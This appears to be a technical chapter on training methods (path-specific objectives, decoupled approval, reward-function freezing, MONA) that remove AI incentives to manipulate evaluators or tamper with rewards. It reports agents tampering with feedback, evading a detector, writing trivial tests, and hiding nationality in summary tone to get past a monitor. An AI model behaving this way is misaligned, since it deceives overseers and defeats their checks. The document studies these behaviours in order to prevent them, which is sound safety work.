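Whichever baseline the developers choose, the filled-in value must not depend on the action being scored or on anything that action affects. It may depend on things the action cannot change, such as the state of the software or what the evaluator believed beforehand.

The most obvious violation is to use the belief she actually forms after reading the report. As Farquhar and colleagues note, this restores the ordinary objective. When the software is broken, a false report again scores 1 and a true one scores 0.2.

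Indirect violations are harder to notice. Suppose the software stays broken for two weeks and the evaluator initially believes it is broken. Every Monday the developers record her belief and use it to score that week's report, and training maximizes the total score for both weeks. A false first report earns nothing that week, because the recorded belief is "broken" and the report fails the log check. But the evaluator believes the report, so the second Monday's record is "works". An honest second report then earns 1 for the recorded belief and 0.2 for passing the log check, which brings the two-week total to 1.2. Two honest reports earn 0.2 each, or 0.4 in total, so the assistant scores higher by lying in the first week.

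To prevent this, the developers can score all the effects of the first report using the first Monday's belief. A false first report followed by an honest one then scores 0.2, compared with 0.4 for two honest reports. They can score the second report using the second Monday's belief, because that report cannot change it.

### How the choice of baseline changes the best report

In the original report example, the reward is the sum of two parts, so every baseline makes honesty optimal. Now suppose the developers give the 0.2 bonus for a true report only if the evaluator believes the software works. The table gives the scores when the software is broken, leaving out the constant.

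| Belief used in the score | Reporting "works" | Reporting "broken" | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "broken" (honest baseline) | 0 | 0 | either |
| "works" (fixed belief) | 1 | 1.2 | "broken" |
| "works" with probability 0.7 (usual rate) | 0.7 | 0.84 | "broken" |

When the software is broken, the honest baseline leaves the assistant indifferent between a true and a false report, because the developers never give the bonus to an assistant whose evaluator believes the software is broken. With the belief fixed at "works", the assistant gains 0.2 by telling the truth. When the software works, both baselines fill in "works", and the true report scores 1.2 against 1 for the false one. The fixed belief is wrong in 30% of cases but makes the assistant honest in every case, whereas the honest baseline makes it honest only when the software works.

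A different bonus reverses the result. If the developers add 0.2 to the reward when the report agrees with what the evaluator believes, the honest baseline makes the assistant honest. Fixing the belief at "works" makes it report "works" every time, because agreeing then scores 1.2 and disagreeing scores 1. The developers therefore have to work out how each baseline affects the remaining reward, as well as how accurate it is.

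Farquhar and colleagues add that the baseline should not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs that training settles on a solution would no longer apply. Suppose the first bonus uses the assistant's current behaviour as the default, and the assistant always reports "works". The filled-in belief is then "works", so training moves the assistant towards honesty. Once it is honest, the filled-in belief for broken software becomes "broken" and both reports score 0. A penalty of 0.01 for writing the explanation that goes with "broken" is then enough to push the assistant back to always reporting "works", and the cycle can start again.

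### What experiments can measure in one step

Developers without a simulator might hope to estimate the score from experiments on real evaluators. For a single report *a* and a default $\bar a$, two experiments seem to be enough. One sends evaluators the default report and records what they believe. The other sets both the report and the belief, and records the reward. (Setting a belief is itself difficult, but another trusted source might be able to do it.) The developers then combine the results:

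$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{a,\,B_{\bar a}}\big] = \sum_b P(B_{\bar a} = b)\;\mathbb{E}[U_{a,b}].$$

The left side is the average reward when the assistant sends report *a* but the evaluator believes what she would have believed after the default. The formula is correct if the belief a person would form after the default is independent of the reward she would produce under report *a* and a given belief. Nobody can test this assumption, because it links what one person would do under two different treatments (Shpitser, 2012, *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*). The assumption holds in any structural causal model with independent noise terms, so a modeller who uses such a model has already accepted it.

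It fails if, for example, half of all evaluators are lenient and nobody has recorded which ones. Suppose only lenient evaluators believe in the software after the default report, and only lenient evaluators who believe in it give a reward of 1. The true average reward is then 0.5. In the experiments, half of all evaluators believe after the default report, and half give the reward when the experimenters make everyone believe. The formula multiplies these figures and gives 0.25.

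*Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) derives bounds that avoid the untestable assumption when all the variables have two values. Here the bounds apply to the share of evaluators who would believe after the default and would also give the reward if they believed. Each of these two conditions holds for half the population, and the two halves could overlap completely or not at all, so the bounds are 0 and 0.5. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) calls the weaker kind of assumption "single world" because it imposes only restrictions that somebody could in principle verify.

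If the developers can measure leniency, they can apply the formula to each group separately and get the correct 0.5. This works only if the assistant's report does not change how lenient an evaluator is.

An experiment can sometimes measure the quantity directly. Robins and Richardson discuss a nicotine-free cigarette. They suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, and that the rest of the smoke affects them only in other ways. People who smoked this cigarette would have the blood pressure of non-smokers but still get the other effects of smoking. The report example allows the same separation, because the developers can send the default report to the evaluator and the actual report to the log check, then observe the total reward.

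### Why several steps are harder

The untestable assumption is no longer enough when one variable lies on both a permitted path and a blocked path. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness, because the calculation requires it to give two different accounts of what the agent did. Their theorem covers models with independent noise terms. Experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is a variable *W*, other than the decision, with

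- a permitted path from the decision to *W*,
- a permitted path from *W* to the outcome, and
- a blocked path from *W* to the outcome.

(Farquhar and colleagues' restatement contains an extra "no", which reverses the condition.)

The shared folder from the earlier example can be such a variable. The assistant's action *A* changes the folder *F*. An automatic check reads the folder, and the evaluator reads it a week later. The diagram therefore has the paths *A* → *F* → *U* and *A* → *F* → *B* → *U*, and the objective blocks the arrow *F* → *B*. Calculating the score requires running the check on the folder as the actual action left it and estimating the evaluator's belief from the folder as the default action would have left it.

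The single report has no recanting witness, because the blocked arrow *R* → *B* starts at the decision. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that each arrow out of the decision then needs only one value of the decision. In the general model with several steps, the ordinary state after the first action is nearly always a recanting witness, because it affects both later rewards and the later delicate state. The folder would not be a recanting witness if it affected the reward only through the evaluator's belief, because the modeller could then block *A* → *F* instead and get the same effect.

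Avin and colleagues prove that identification fails by building two models that agree on every possible experiment but give different path-specific effects. Their equations fit the folder example. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of project, which nobody can tell apart, and a folder ends up either complete or incomplete. If the folder is complete, the evaluator believes the software works and the check passes. The reward is 1 if she believes the software works, the check passes, or both.

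| Kind of project | Folder after the actual action | Folder after the default, model 1 | Folder after the default, model 2 | Score, model 1 | Score, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | complete | incomplete | complete | 1 | 1 |
| second | incomplete | complete | complete | 1 | 1 |
| third | incomplete | complete | incomplete | 1 | 0 |

In both models, the actual action leaves a third of folders complete and the default leaves two thirds complete. An experimenter who tries each action on many projects will see the same results either way. But the average score is 1 in the first model and 2/3 in the second, because it depends on whether the *same* project would have had a complete folder under both actions. (Avin and colleagues add a coin flip to the reward, which makes the two figures 1 and 5/6.)

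### Assumptions, bounds and simulators

Robins and Richardson describe two further assumptions, either of which would determine the answer. One is that the two potential values of the witness are independent. In the folder example, the chance that neither action leaves a complete folder would then be 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so the average score would be 7/9. The other is that one potential value determines the other, for instance because individuals keep the same rank under both actions. In the folder example, this could mean that any project whose folder is complete after the actual action would also have had a complete one after the default. This gives the second model and a score of 2/3.

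No data can show which assumption is right, and Robins and Richardson advise against adopting either just to obtain an answer. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still treats effects with a recanting witness as generally impossible to identify without stronger assumptions.

Here too, we can bound the score. It lies between 2/3 and 1, because between two thirds and all of the projects have a complete folder under one action or the other. Bounds are enough for training if they show which action is better. For example, the developers don't need exact scores if an honest action scores between 0.6 and 0.8 and a deceptive one between 0.2 and 0.5.

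A simpler reward can also remove the difficulty. Avin and colleagues mention that linear models allow identification even with a recanting witness. If the reward in the folder example were 1 for the belief plus 1 for the check, the developers could estimate each part separately, and the average would be 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 in both models. Developers who can choose how to combine rewards therefore have a reason to add them together.

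Another solution is to restore the starting conditions and try the other action. Robins and Richardson note that this would reveal the nested quantity but is usually impossible with people. An evaluator, for example, can't reliably forget a report. Folders and programs are easier to restore. The developers could copy a project folder, run the default on one copy and the actual action on the other, and observe both.

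A simulator extends this to the evaluator, because the developers can rerun it with the same noise terms. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe path-specific objectives as identifiable in simulation. The score is then exact for the simulated person, but not necessarily for a real one. Either model in the table could serve as the simulator, and both would pass every experimental comparison with real projects, so developers make the untestable assumption when they choose which model's equations to write.

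### Measuring the belief

All of these methods need some measurement of beliefs, which Farquhar and colleagues list among the unsolved practical difficulties. The agent does not need to see the measurements. The developers can keep them private and use them to calculate the score, as long as the objective blocks the paths to both the observed and the unobserved parts of the delicate state.

The most direct method is a survey in which the developers ask the evaluator, before she reads the report, how likely she thinks it is that the software works. They can use her answer as a fixed state, or collect many answers over time to build a state baseline. The timing of the question matters more than its wording, because if they ask her after she has read the report what she would have thought without it, the report can influence her answer. Asking beforehand may also affect her by making her read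 more critically, but it does so before the assistant acts.

Behaviour shows what an evaluator is prepared to act on, which depends on both her beliefs and what is at stake. Suppose she gains 1 by releasing working software and loses 9 by releasing broken software. She should release it only if she thinks it is at least 90% likely to work. She might therefore hold it back while thinking it 80% likely to work, in which case developers would be wrong to record her belief as "broken".

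A learned model can predict an evaluator's beliefs from what was known before the report. To train one for a policy baseline, the developers could choose some evaluators at random, send them only default reports and record what they believe. The model then predicts what other evaluators would have believed after the default. Its predictions will be less reliable for people or software unlike those in the sample. Its average accuracy also does not show how any one evaluator would have reacted to both the default report and the actual one.

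Even with a perfect measurement of the belief, the developers may not be able to calculate the reward. If the evaluator gives a rating after reading the actual report, they cannot change the belief that rating was based on. They need a second model that predicts her rating from the report and the filled-in belief, without using the actual rating as an input.

### Biased scores and restored incentives

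Farquhar and colleagues accept that their approximations will sometimes be inaccurate, but argue that all of them remove the incentive to control the delicate state. This is true only of errors that the agent's action cannot affect, because other errors make the score depend on the person's belief again.

| Mistake | Can the report change the filled-in belief? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| freezing a belief that would have changed anyway | no | biased score |
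| using a simulator that misjudges evaluators' reactions to the default | no | biased score |
| recording the wrong belief before the report | no | biased score |
| asking the evaluator after the report | yes | incentive returns |
| refitting the usual rate to evaluators who read the assistant's reports | yes, through later updates | incentive returns |
| letting evaluators with default reports talk to the others | yes | incentive returns |

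A biased score can still produce bad behaviour. For example, the fixed belief made the assistant agree with the evaluator to earn a bonus. But the assistant gains nothing by changing what the evaluator believes, and the developers can correct the problem by changing the baseline or the remaining reward.

The second kind of error can be partial. Suppose the developers estimate the honest baseline from evaluators who receive honest reports, but a fraction *w* of them hear from colleagues what the assistant reported and believe that instead. In the original report example with broken software, a false report then scores *w* on average and a true one scores 0.2. Lying scores higher if more than a fifth of these evaluators hear the assistant's version. Below that level, honesty still scores higher, but only because the log bonus outweighs what the assistant could gain through the belief. Farquhar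 and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier training method that reuses its comparison for several steps, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

Developers can test for this kind of error by changing only the assistant's report, keeping all the noise terms the same, and checking whether any filled-in value changes, including values for later weeks and values from models they have since refitted. This test finds leaks inside the training code. To find out whether evaluators share information between groups, developers would have to vary the reports given to one group and measure the beliefs of the other.

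## Simpler training changes that cut the same path

A path-specific objective requires developers to estimate a belief that the evaluator never formed. Several other changes to training avoid this estimate or replace it with something easier to obtain. Each blocks influence at a different point between the system's decision and its reward, so they do not all stop the same kinds of manipulation.

### Feedback on an action the system did not take

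In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train agents on approval, a score that a supervisor gives an action, taking its later consequences into account. Training therefore only has to maximize the score of the current action. Ordinarily, the supervisor scores an action after the system has taken it, when the action may already have changed her mood or damaged the device that records her score.

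Decoupled approval separates the action from the feedback:

1. The policy picks an action and, independently, a second action called the query.
2. The system carries out the action.
3. The supervisor scores the query.
4. Training uses that score to make the query more or less likely in future.

This cuts the arrow from an action to the feedback on that action. The action can still distort the score, but the distorted score no longer rewards that action. The implied baseline is another action drawn from the current policy.

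The guarantee assumes that any distortion adds the same amount $c$ to the score of every possible query. Let $\delta(k)$ be the supervisor's true approval of query $k$. A standard training method, the policy gradient, then changes the policy on average by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

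We can treat $c$ separately on the right side because the policy draws the action and the query independently. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all queries must add up to 1, so training cannot raise them all at once. The average change is therefore the same as with undistorted approval.

In the report example with broken software, suppose the assistant sends "works" with probability $p$, and the evaluator believes the report she is sent but scores a separately drawn one. She gives the drawn report 1 if she believes the software works, and the log check adds 0.2 if the drawn report is true. On average, "works" scores $p$ and "broken" scores $p + 0.2$, so training favours honesty whatever $p$ is.

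The result changes if she gives the 1 to any drawn report that agrees with her belief. Then "works" scores $p$ and "broken" scores $1 - p + 0.2$. If the assistant already lies more than 60% of the time, "works" scores higher and training makes lying more common. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the score specifically for queries about itself. They consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method still works when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, which in this example means below 60%.

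The experiments test the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. An episode counts as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
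| ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| ordinary, with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on approval one step at a time, and decoupling reduces tampering further. The best decoupled agent disturbs the blocks no more often than an agent that gains nothing by disturbing them. The agent trained against a detector learned to tamper without triggering it, and did so in 46% of episodes.

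A network trained on the true reward supplied the approval scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well human supervisors would do. Decoupling makes their task harder because they have to judge the consequences of an action the agent didn't take.

### Keeping the current reward function

An agent can also gain by changing the function that turns outcomes into reward, either by editing its code or by influencing the feedback that trains it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose. At each step $k$, the agent scores all predicted future states with its current reward function. Its objective changes from $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ to $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$, where $\Theta_t$ is the reward function at time $t$. This cuts the arrow from later reward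 functions to the reward, with the current function held fixed as the baseline.

In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds to a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past her, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both objects and then collects both.

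When the agent plans with its current reward function, what it does depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it expects a corrected function to change what it does later, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow the present function, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, and it gathers diamonds once she corrects it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that this second kind of agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and the reward depends on the state of the world, not on later versions of the function. The drawback is that such an agent may act inconsistently, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and later having to remove them.

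Developers can apply the same idea to a model of an evaluator's preferences by training it on her past ratings and then freezing it. The report assistant would then gain nothing by changing what she likes, but it could still gain by lying. If the frozen model gives 1 whenever she believes the software works, a false report can earn that 1 by changing her belief, which is the model's input.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat tampering with the input as a separate problem. One remedy they discuss, proposed by Bill Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world. An assistant that has seen that the software is broken can't raise such a reward by telling someone else that it works. But the developers need a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

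### Counterfactual and uninfluenceable rewards

An agent with a frozen reward function can't prepare for corrections. A counterfactual reward function allows this by using the function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. For each policy it considers, the agent

1. predicts the future states and the user's corrections,
2. infers from them what the user wants,
3. simulates how the reward function would have developed under the safe policy, and
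4. scores the predicted states with the simulated function.

This method cuts the path from the agent's actions to its reward function and uses a safe policy as the baseline. In the grid, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how she makes corrections predicts that she would have switched the reward to diamonds under that policy, so it gathers diamonds. However, it may ignore a real correction that she would not have made under the safe policy. Like the frozen function, this method also leaves the incentive to lie about the input.

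In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while maximizing it. Such an agent may manipulate the learning process, refuse to learn, or make choices that are worse under every reward function it considers possible. The paper defines two safeguards. A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, and uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment.

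Suppose an evaluator is equally likely to want short or detailed reports. The assistant can earn a reward of 1 if she wants short reports but only 0.4 if she wants detailed ones, which are harder to write. If it asks her which she wants, it earns 0.7 on average. If it can talk her into wanting short reports, it earns 1, so the process for learning what she wants is riggable.

Now suppose the assistant cannot persuade her, but can choose to record either her answer or the opposite. The record will be "short" half the time either way, so the assistant cannot change the average. The process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable, because the assistant can still choose a record that doesn't reflect what she wants.

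Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. The example suggests why the size of the set matters. If the set also included evaluators who want short reports with probability 0.9, reversing the answers would change the average from 0.9 to 0.1, so the process would be riggable.

One way to build an uninfluenceable process is direct learning, in which the agent treats the user's wishes as a fixed unknown and her feedback as evidence about them. Her wishes act as the baseline, and no arrow leads to them from the agent's actions. If the assistant misleads the evaluator, her favourable rating is little evidence of what she wants, so the assistant gains nothing from it.

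Direct learning works only if the developers correctly specify how a person's wishes produce their feedback, including when that person has been misled. The agent can't learn this relation from data because it never observes the wishes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that the agent also keeps an incentive to obtain information, which could lead it to interrogate people forcefully.

### Taylor's rule for ignoring a channel

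In the 2016 post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Jessica Taylor formalizes an idea of Chris Olah's. An action $A$ affects an outcome $C$ both directly and through a channel $B$, which the agent is supposed to ignore. Let $d$ be the probabilities with which the agent actually chooses its actions, and $d'$ an alternative. Taylor's post scores the alternative by

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

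The rule scores each alternative to the agent's usual behaviour $d$ as if the channel still responded to $d$ while everything else responded to the alternative. It accepts $d$ if no alternative scores higher than $d$. This cuts the arrow $A \rightarrow B$ and uses the agent's own behaviour as the baseline.

A solution always exists, but the agent may have to choose at random. This baseline made training cycle in an earlier example, where a true report earned a bonus of 0.2 only if the evaluator believed the software worked, and reporting "broken" carried a penalty of 0.01. If the assistant reports broken software as working with probability $p$, the false report scores $p$ and the true one scores $1.2p - 0.01$. The two scores are equal at $p = 0.05$, so Taylor's rule requires the assistant to lie in 5% of the cases where the software is broken.

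In Taylor's own example, an AI system can shut down immediately, press its shutdown button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips, or destroy the button and make 9. Making 10 paperclips leads people to press the button. If the button stays unpressed, the system earns 1 per paperclip. If the button is pressed, the system earns 10 if it shut down immediately, 5 if it pressed the button, and 0 otherwise.

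The only solution is to shut down at once half the time and make 10 paperclips half the time. Each action scores 5, because the rule treats the button as pressed with probability 0.5 whatever the system does. In reality, the system gets no reward either way, because nobody presses the button if it shuts down without making paperclips, and somebody does if it makes them. The rule removes the incentive to control the button, but the system performs as badly as possible.

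A comment on the post describes another drawback. Suppose a coin toss determines whether someone presses a button, and the system sees the coin. It earns 1.2 for a paperclip if the button is pressed and 1 for a staple if it is not. Following the coin would earn it 1.1 on average, but Taylor's rule makes it ignore the coin and always produce paperclips, for an average of 0.6. A path-specific objective avoids this problem because the actual and default simulations share their noise terms, including the coin toss.

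Stuart Armstrong's reply, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests filling in the channel with a separate, fixed distribution over actions. This removes the circularity, but the fixed distribution may poorly match the agent's real situation. If random actions never lead people to press the button, for example, the agent will be sure that nobody will press it, so it won't check.

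A later comment raises the more serious objection that Armstrong's formula conditions on the channel's value when it should set that value by intervention. An agent could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to stay unpressed only if the agent wins. Conditioning on an unpressed button would then imply that the agent had won.

### Moving learners between environments

Some systems can benefit later by changing a person now. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, shows that a learner may start doing this when developers add meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts or selects learners by their results, even if the measure of performance stays the same. The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates several learners through different environments, so that a learner has moved on before it can benefit from the changes it made.

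In the earlier example with two posts, a provocative first post raises the average clicks on a second provocative post from 0.4 to 0.9, while a calm post always gets 0.5. Suppose one learner starts with a provocative post and another with a calm one, and each then chooses the best second post for its current user.

| First post | Clicks without swapping | Clicks with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| provocative | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
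| calm | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |

Context swapping cuts the arrow from a learner's action to its own later reward. The implied baseline is the state in which another learner left the user. Swapping does nothing about influence that increases reward immediately. It also fails if the developers reward the learners for their combined clicks, because the provocative first post still raises the total. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, context swapping worked in simple test environments but not in a simulated content recommender.

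### MONA

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) targets multi-step reward hacking. *MONA* defines this as an undesired strategy that earns high reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient. Such strategies are hard to detect because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA maximizes

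$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. This cuts the arrows from later states and rewards to the utility of the present action, and the overseer's forecast takes their place.

In the earlier two-week example, the assistant lied in the first week because the evaluator's changed belief earned it 1.2 in the second. With MONA, the first report gets credit only for the first week, when a false report earns 0 and a true one 0.2, so the assistant is honest. But MONA does not change the original report example, where the report, the belief and the reward all belong to one step, so lying still earns more. The same applies to the overseer's approval. *MONA* acknowledges that the agent still has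 an incentive to make a rater think its action will turn out well.

### MONA in three test environments

Two of the three test environments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, and have two steps. In the first environment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that should pass them. A second model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. The code's score is the share of tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

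After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it repeated the same test ten times with a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. It earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models received the same scores, and the only difference was whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests. (The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems for training to show any improvement.)

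In the second environment, the model summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalizes any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it in 70% of cases. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

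Ordinary training pushed the score well above this limit, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the swap did not affect it.

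This is good evidence of hidden signalling but weaker evidence that the model learned to evade a monitor. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. *MONA* suggests that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole.

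With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. Even an agent that had learned to block the camera every time stopped doing so when trained with MONA. With noisier approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to solve the task, but at some planning horizons it still performed well without hacking. However, the researchers calculated the approval from the intended reward, which developers usually cannot write down.

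### Approval from outcomes and the cost in performance

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan environment, the researchers also tried basing approval on the outcome when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. Expert forecasts can fail in a similar way. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and forecast a high reward without mentioning that the signal is undesirable.

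If the overseer waits for the actual outcome and bases approval on it, training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and examines learned approval. It treats the cases between approval based on forecasts and approval based on outcomes as an open problem, since MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on what the agent achieves.

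The drawback of MONA is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. The agent can still outperform its overseer. If approval equals the future reward that an expert's policy would earn, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

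Developers can trade some safety for performance by letting the agent optimize over several steps. A longer horizon usually improves results and increases hacking, but not always. In one constructed case, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

The length of a step matters too. In the programming environment, a model could cheat within the second step by writing code that just returns the answers needed to pass its tests. *MONA* advises keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. In January 2025, the paper recommended better monitoring rather than its own method for the systems of the time, and presented the method as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

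### Choosing a method

The methods block different influences, so they can be combined. For example, MONA can stop an assistant from preparing a deception over several weeks, while decoupled approval reduces what it gains from distorting a single score. Only some of the methods remove the gain from the false report in the original example, because that report is rewarded immediately and through the evaluator's belief.

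| Method | Use it against | Baseline | Main requirement | Removes the gain from the false report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decoupled approval | distorting the score for an action | another action from the current policy | the distortion changes all scores equally | yes, under that condition |
| current reward function | changing the reward function or resisting corrections | the present function | the agent plans as though the function will stay the same | no |
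| counterfactual reward function | changing the reward function when the agent should anticipate corrections | the function under a safe policy | a good prediction of the user's corrections | no |
| direct learning | steering what the system learns about people's wishes | the user's actual wishes | a correct model of how wishes produce feedback | yes, if the model covers misled people |
| Taylor's rule | influence through one known channel | the agent's own behaviour | a policy that is optimal given its own effect on the channel | yes, if the channel is her belief |
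| moving learners | changing a person for later gain | the person as other learners left her | the gain arrives after the move | no |
| MONA | schemes that need several steps | the overseer's forecast | approval that does not depend on outcomes | no |

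## Testing the trained agent, and why harm can remain

Developers still have to test how the trained system affects people, whichever training method they choose. A path-specific objective doesn't reward the system for influencing a delicate state, but the system can still influence it as a side effect. A simulated recommender shows how much this side effect matters.

### The recommender experiment

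Farquhar and colleagues used a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built for studying context swapping. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step it samples users, and a small neural network picks an article type for each. The probability that a user clicks depends on how much her type likes that type of article, and each click earns a reward of 1.

The recommendations then change the users in two ways. Those who click become more loyal, so the simulation draws their type more often. User types also become more interested in the articles the network has just shown them. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as the delicate state and loyalty as part of the ordinary state, because they think a service may earn loyalty by being good but should not try to change people's preferences.

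The networks learn in two ways as well. Each one gradually adjusts its own recommendations. In addition, the simulation runs 20 environments side by side, and every 10 steps it replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. This selection can favour a network whose users have become easier to predict, so Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the score that decides which networks to copy. They tried all three kinds of baseline:

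- The fixed state scored each network as though its users still had their original preferences.
- The policy baseline used the preferences that users would have developed if they had seen random articles.
- The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite type of article became slightly more of a favourite at every step.

The experiment ran for 2,000 training steps with each of 100 random seeds. With all three baselines, preferences had moved less by the end of training than with no intervention. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, and loyalty changed about as much as without the intervention, so the objective affected only the variable it was meant to protect. The extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time.

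With context swapping, which moves the networks between environments, users' preferences drifted less at first. This was because swapping slowed learning, and a network that recommends poorly doesn't show users the same topic repeatedly. Later, swapping made the networks more accurate, and preferences drifted more.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a recommender that picked articles at random and learned nothing. Preferences drifted under that one too.

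### Drift without an incentive

A smaller, invented case shows why. A user's interest is 0.6 in sport and 0.4 in cooking, and these are also the probabilities that she clicks on an article about each. Every article she sees adds 0.1 to her interest in its topic, and we then divide both figures by 1.1 so that they add up to 1 again.

| Recommender | Articles shown | Average interest in sport after ten articles |
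|---|---|---|
| random | sport or cooking, with equal probability | 0.54 |
| accurate | sport every time | 0.85 |

The random recommender pulls her towards an even split, and the accurate one makes her much more interested in sport. A path-specific recommender that scores articles by her original interests belongs in the second row. It is not rewarded for changing her tastes, but it still shows her sport ten times because 0.6 is more than 0.4. An ordinary recommender would do the same, so removing the incentive makes no difference to this user.

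In the simulation, removing the incentive slowed the drift in user preferences, so selecting networks by their clicks had caused some of it. The rest came from the assumption that people come to like what they see. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that user preferences in this environment are not stable.

The experiment is limited evidence about real recommenders. The simulation's designers chose the rule for how preferences change, and running 100 seeds shows only that the result does not depend on luck within the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues measured how far preferences moved but did not measure whether anyone was worse off. They say they could not supply a corrected reward, which they had done for the barging example, because they don't know what good behaviour towards user preferences would be.

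### How to look for instability

A single example of ordinary behaviour that causes harm is enough to show that a state is unstable. Stability is much harder to prove, and Farquhar and colleagues describe it as an empirical question and a matter of degree.

A tester could compare what happens to similar groups of people who

1. use no system at all,
2. use a system that acts at random,
3. use the path-specific system, and
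4. use a system trained on the ordinary reward.

The first group shows how much people change anyway. The difference between the first and third groups is the path-specific system's side effect, and the difference between the third and fourth is roughly what the new objective prevented. If the second or third group comes to harm, the state is unstable.

A good result in the second group is weak evidence of stability. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user who, given her current worldview, is most interested in content that would radicalize her. If one article in ten is like this, a random recommender will rarely show her one, but an accurate recommender will show them to her constantly. Testers therefore need capable systems as well as random ones, preferably trained on several different rewards unrelated to the delicate state.

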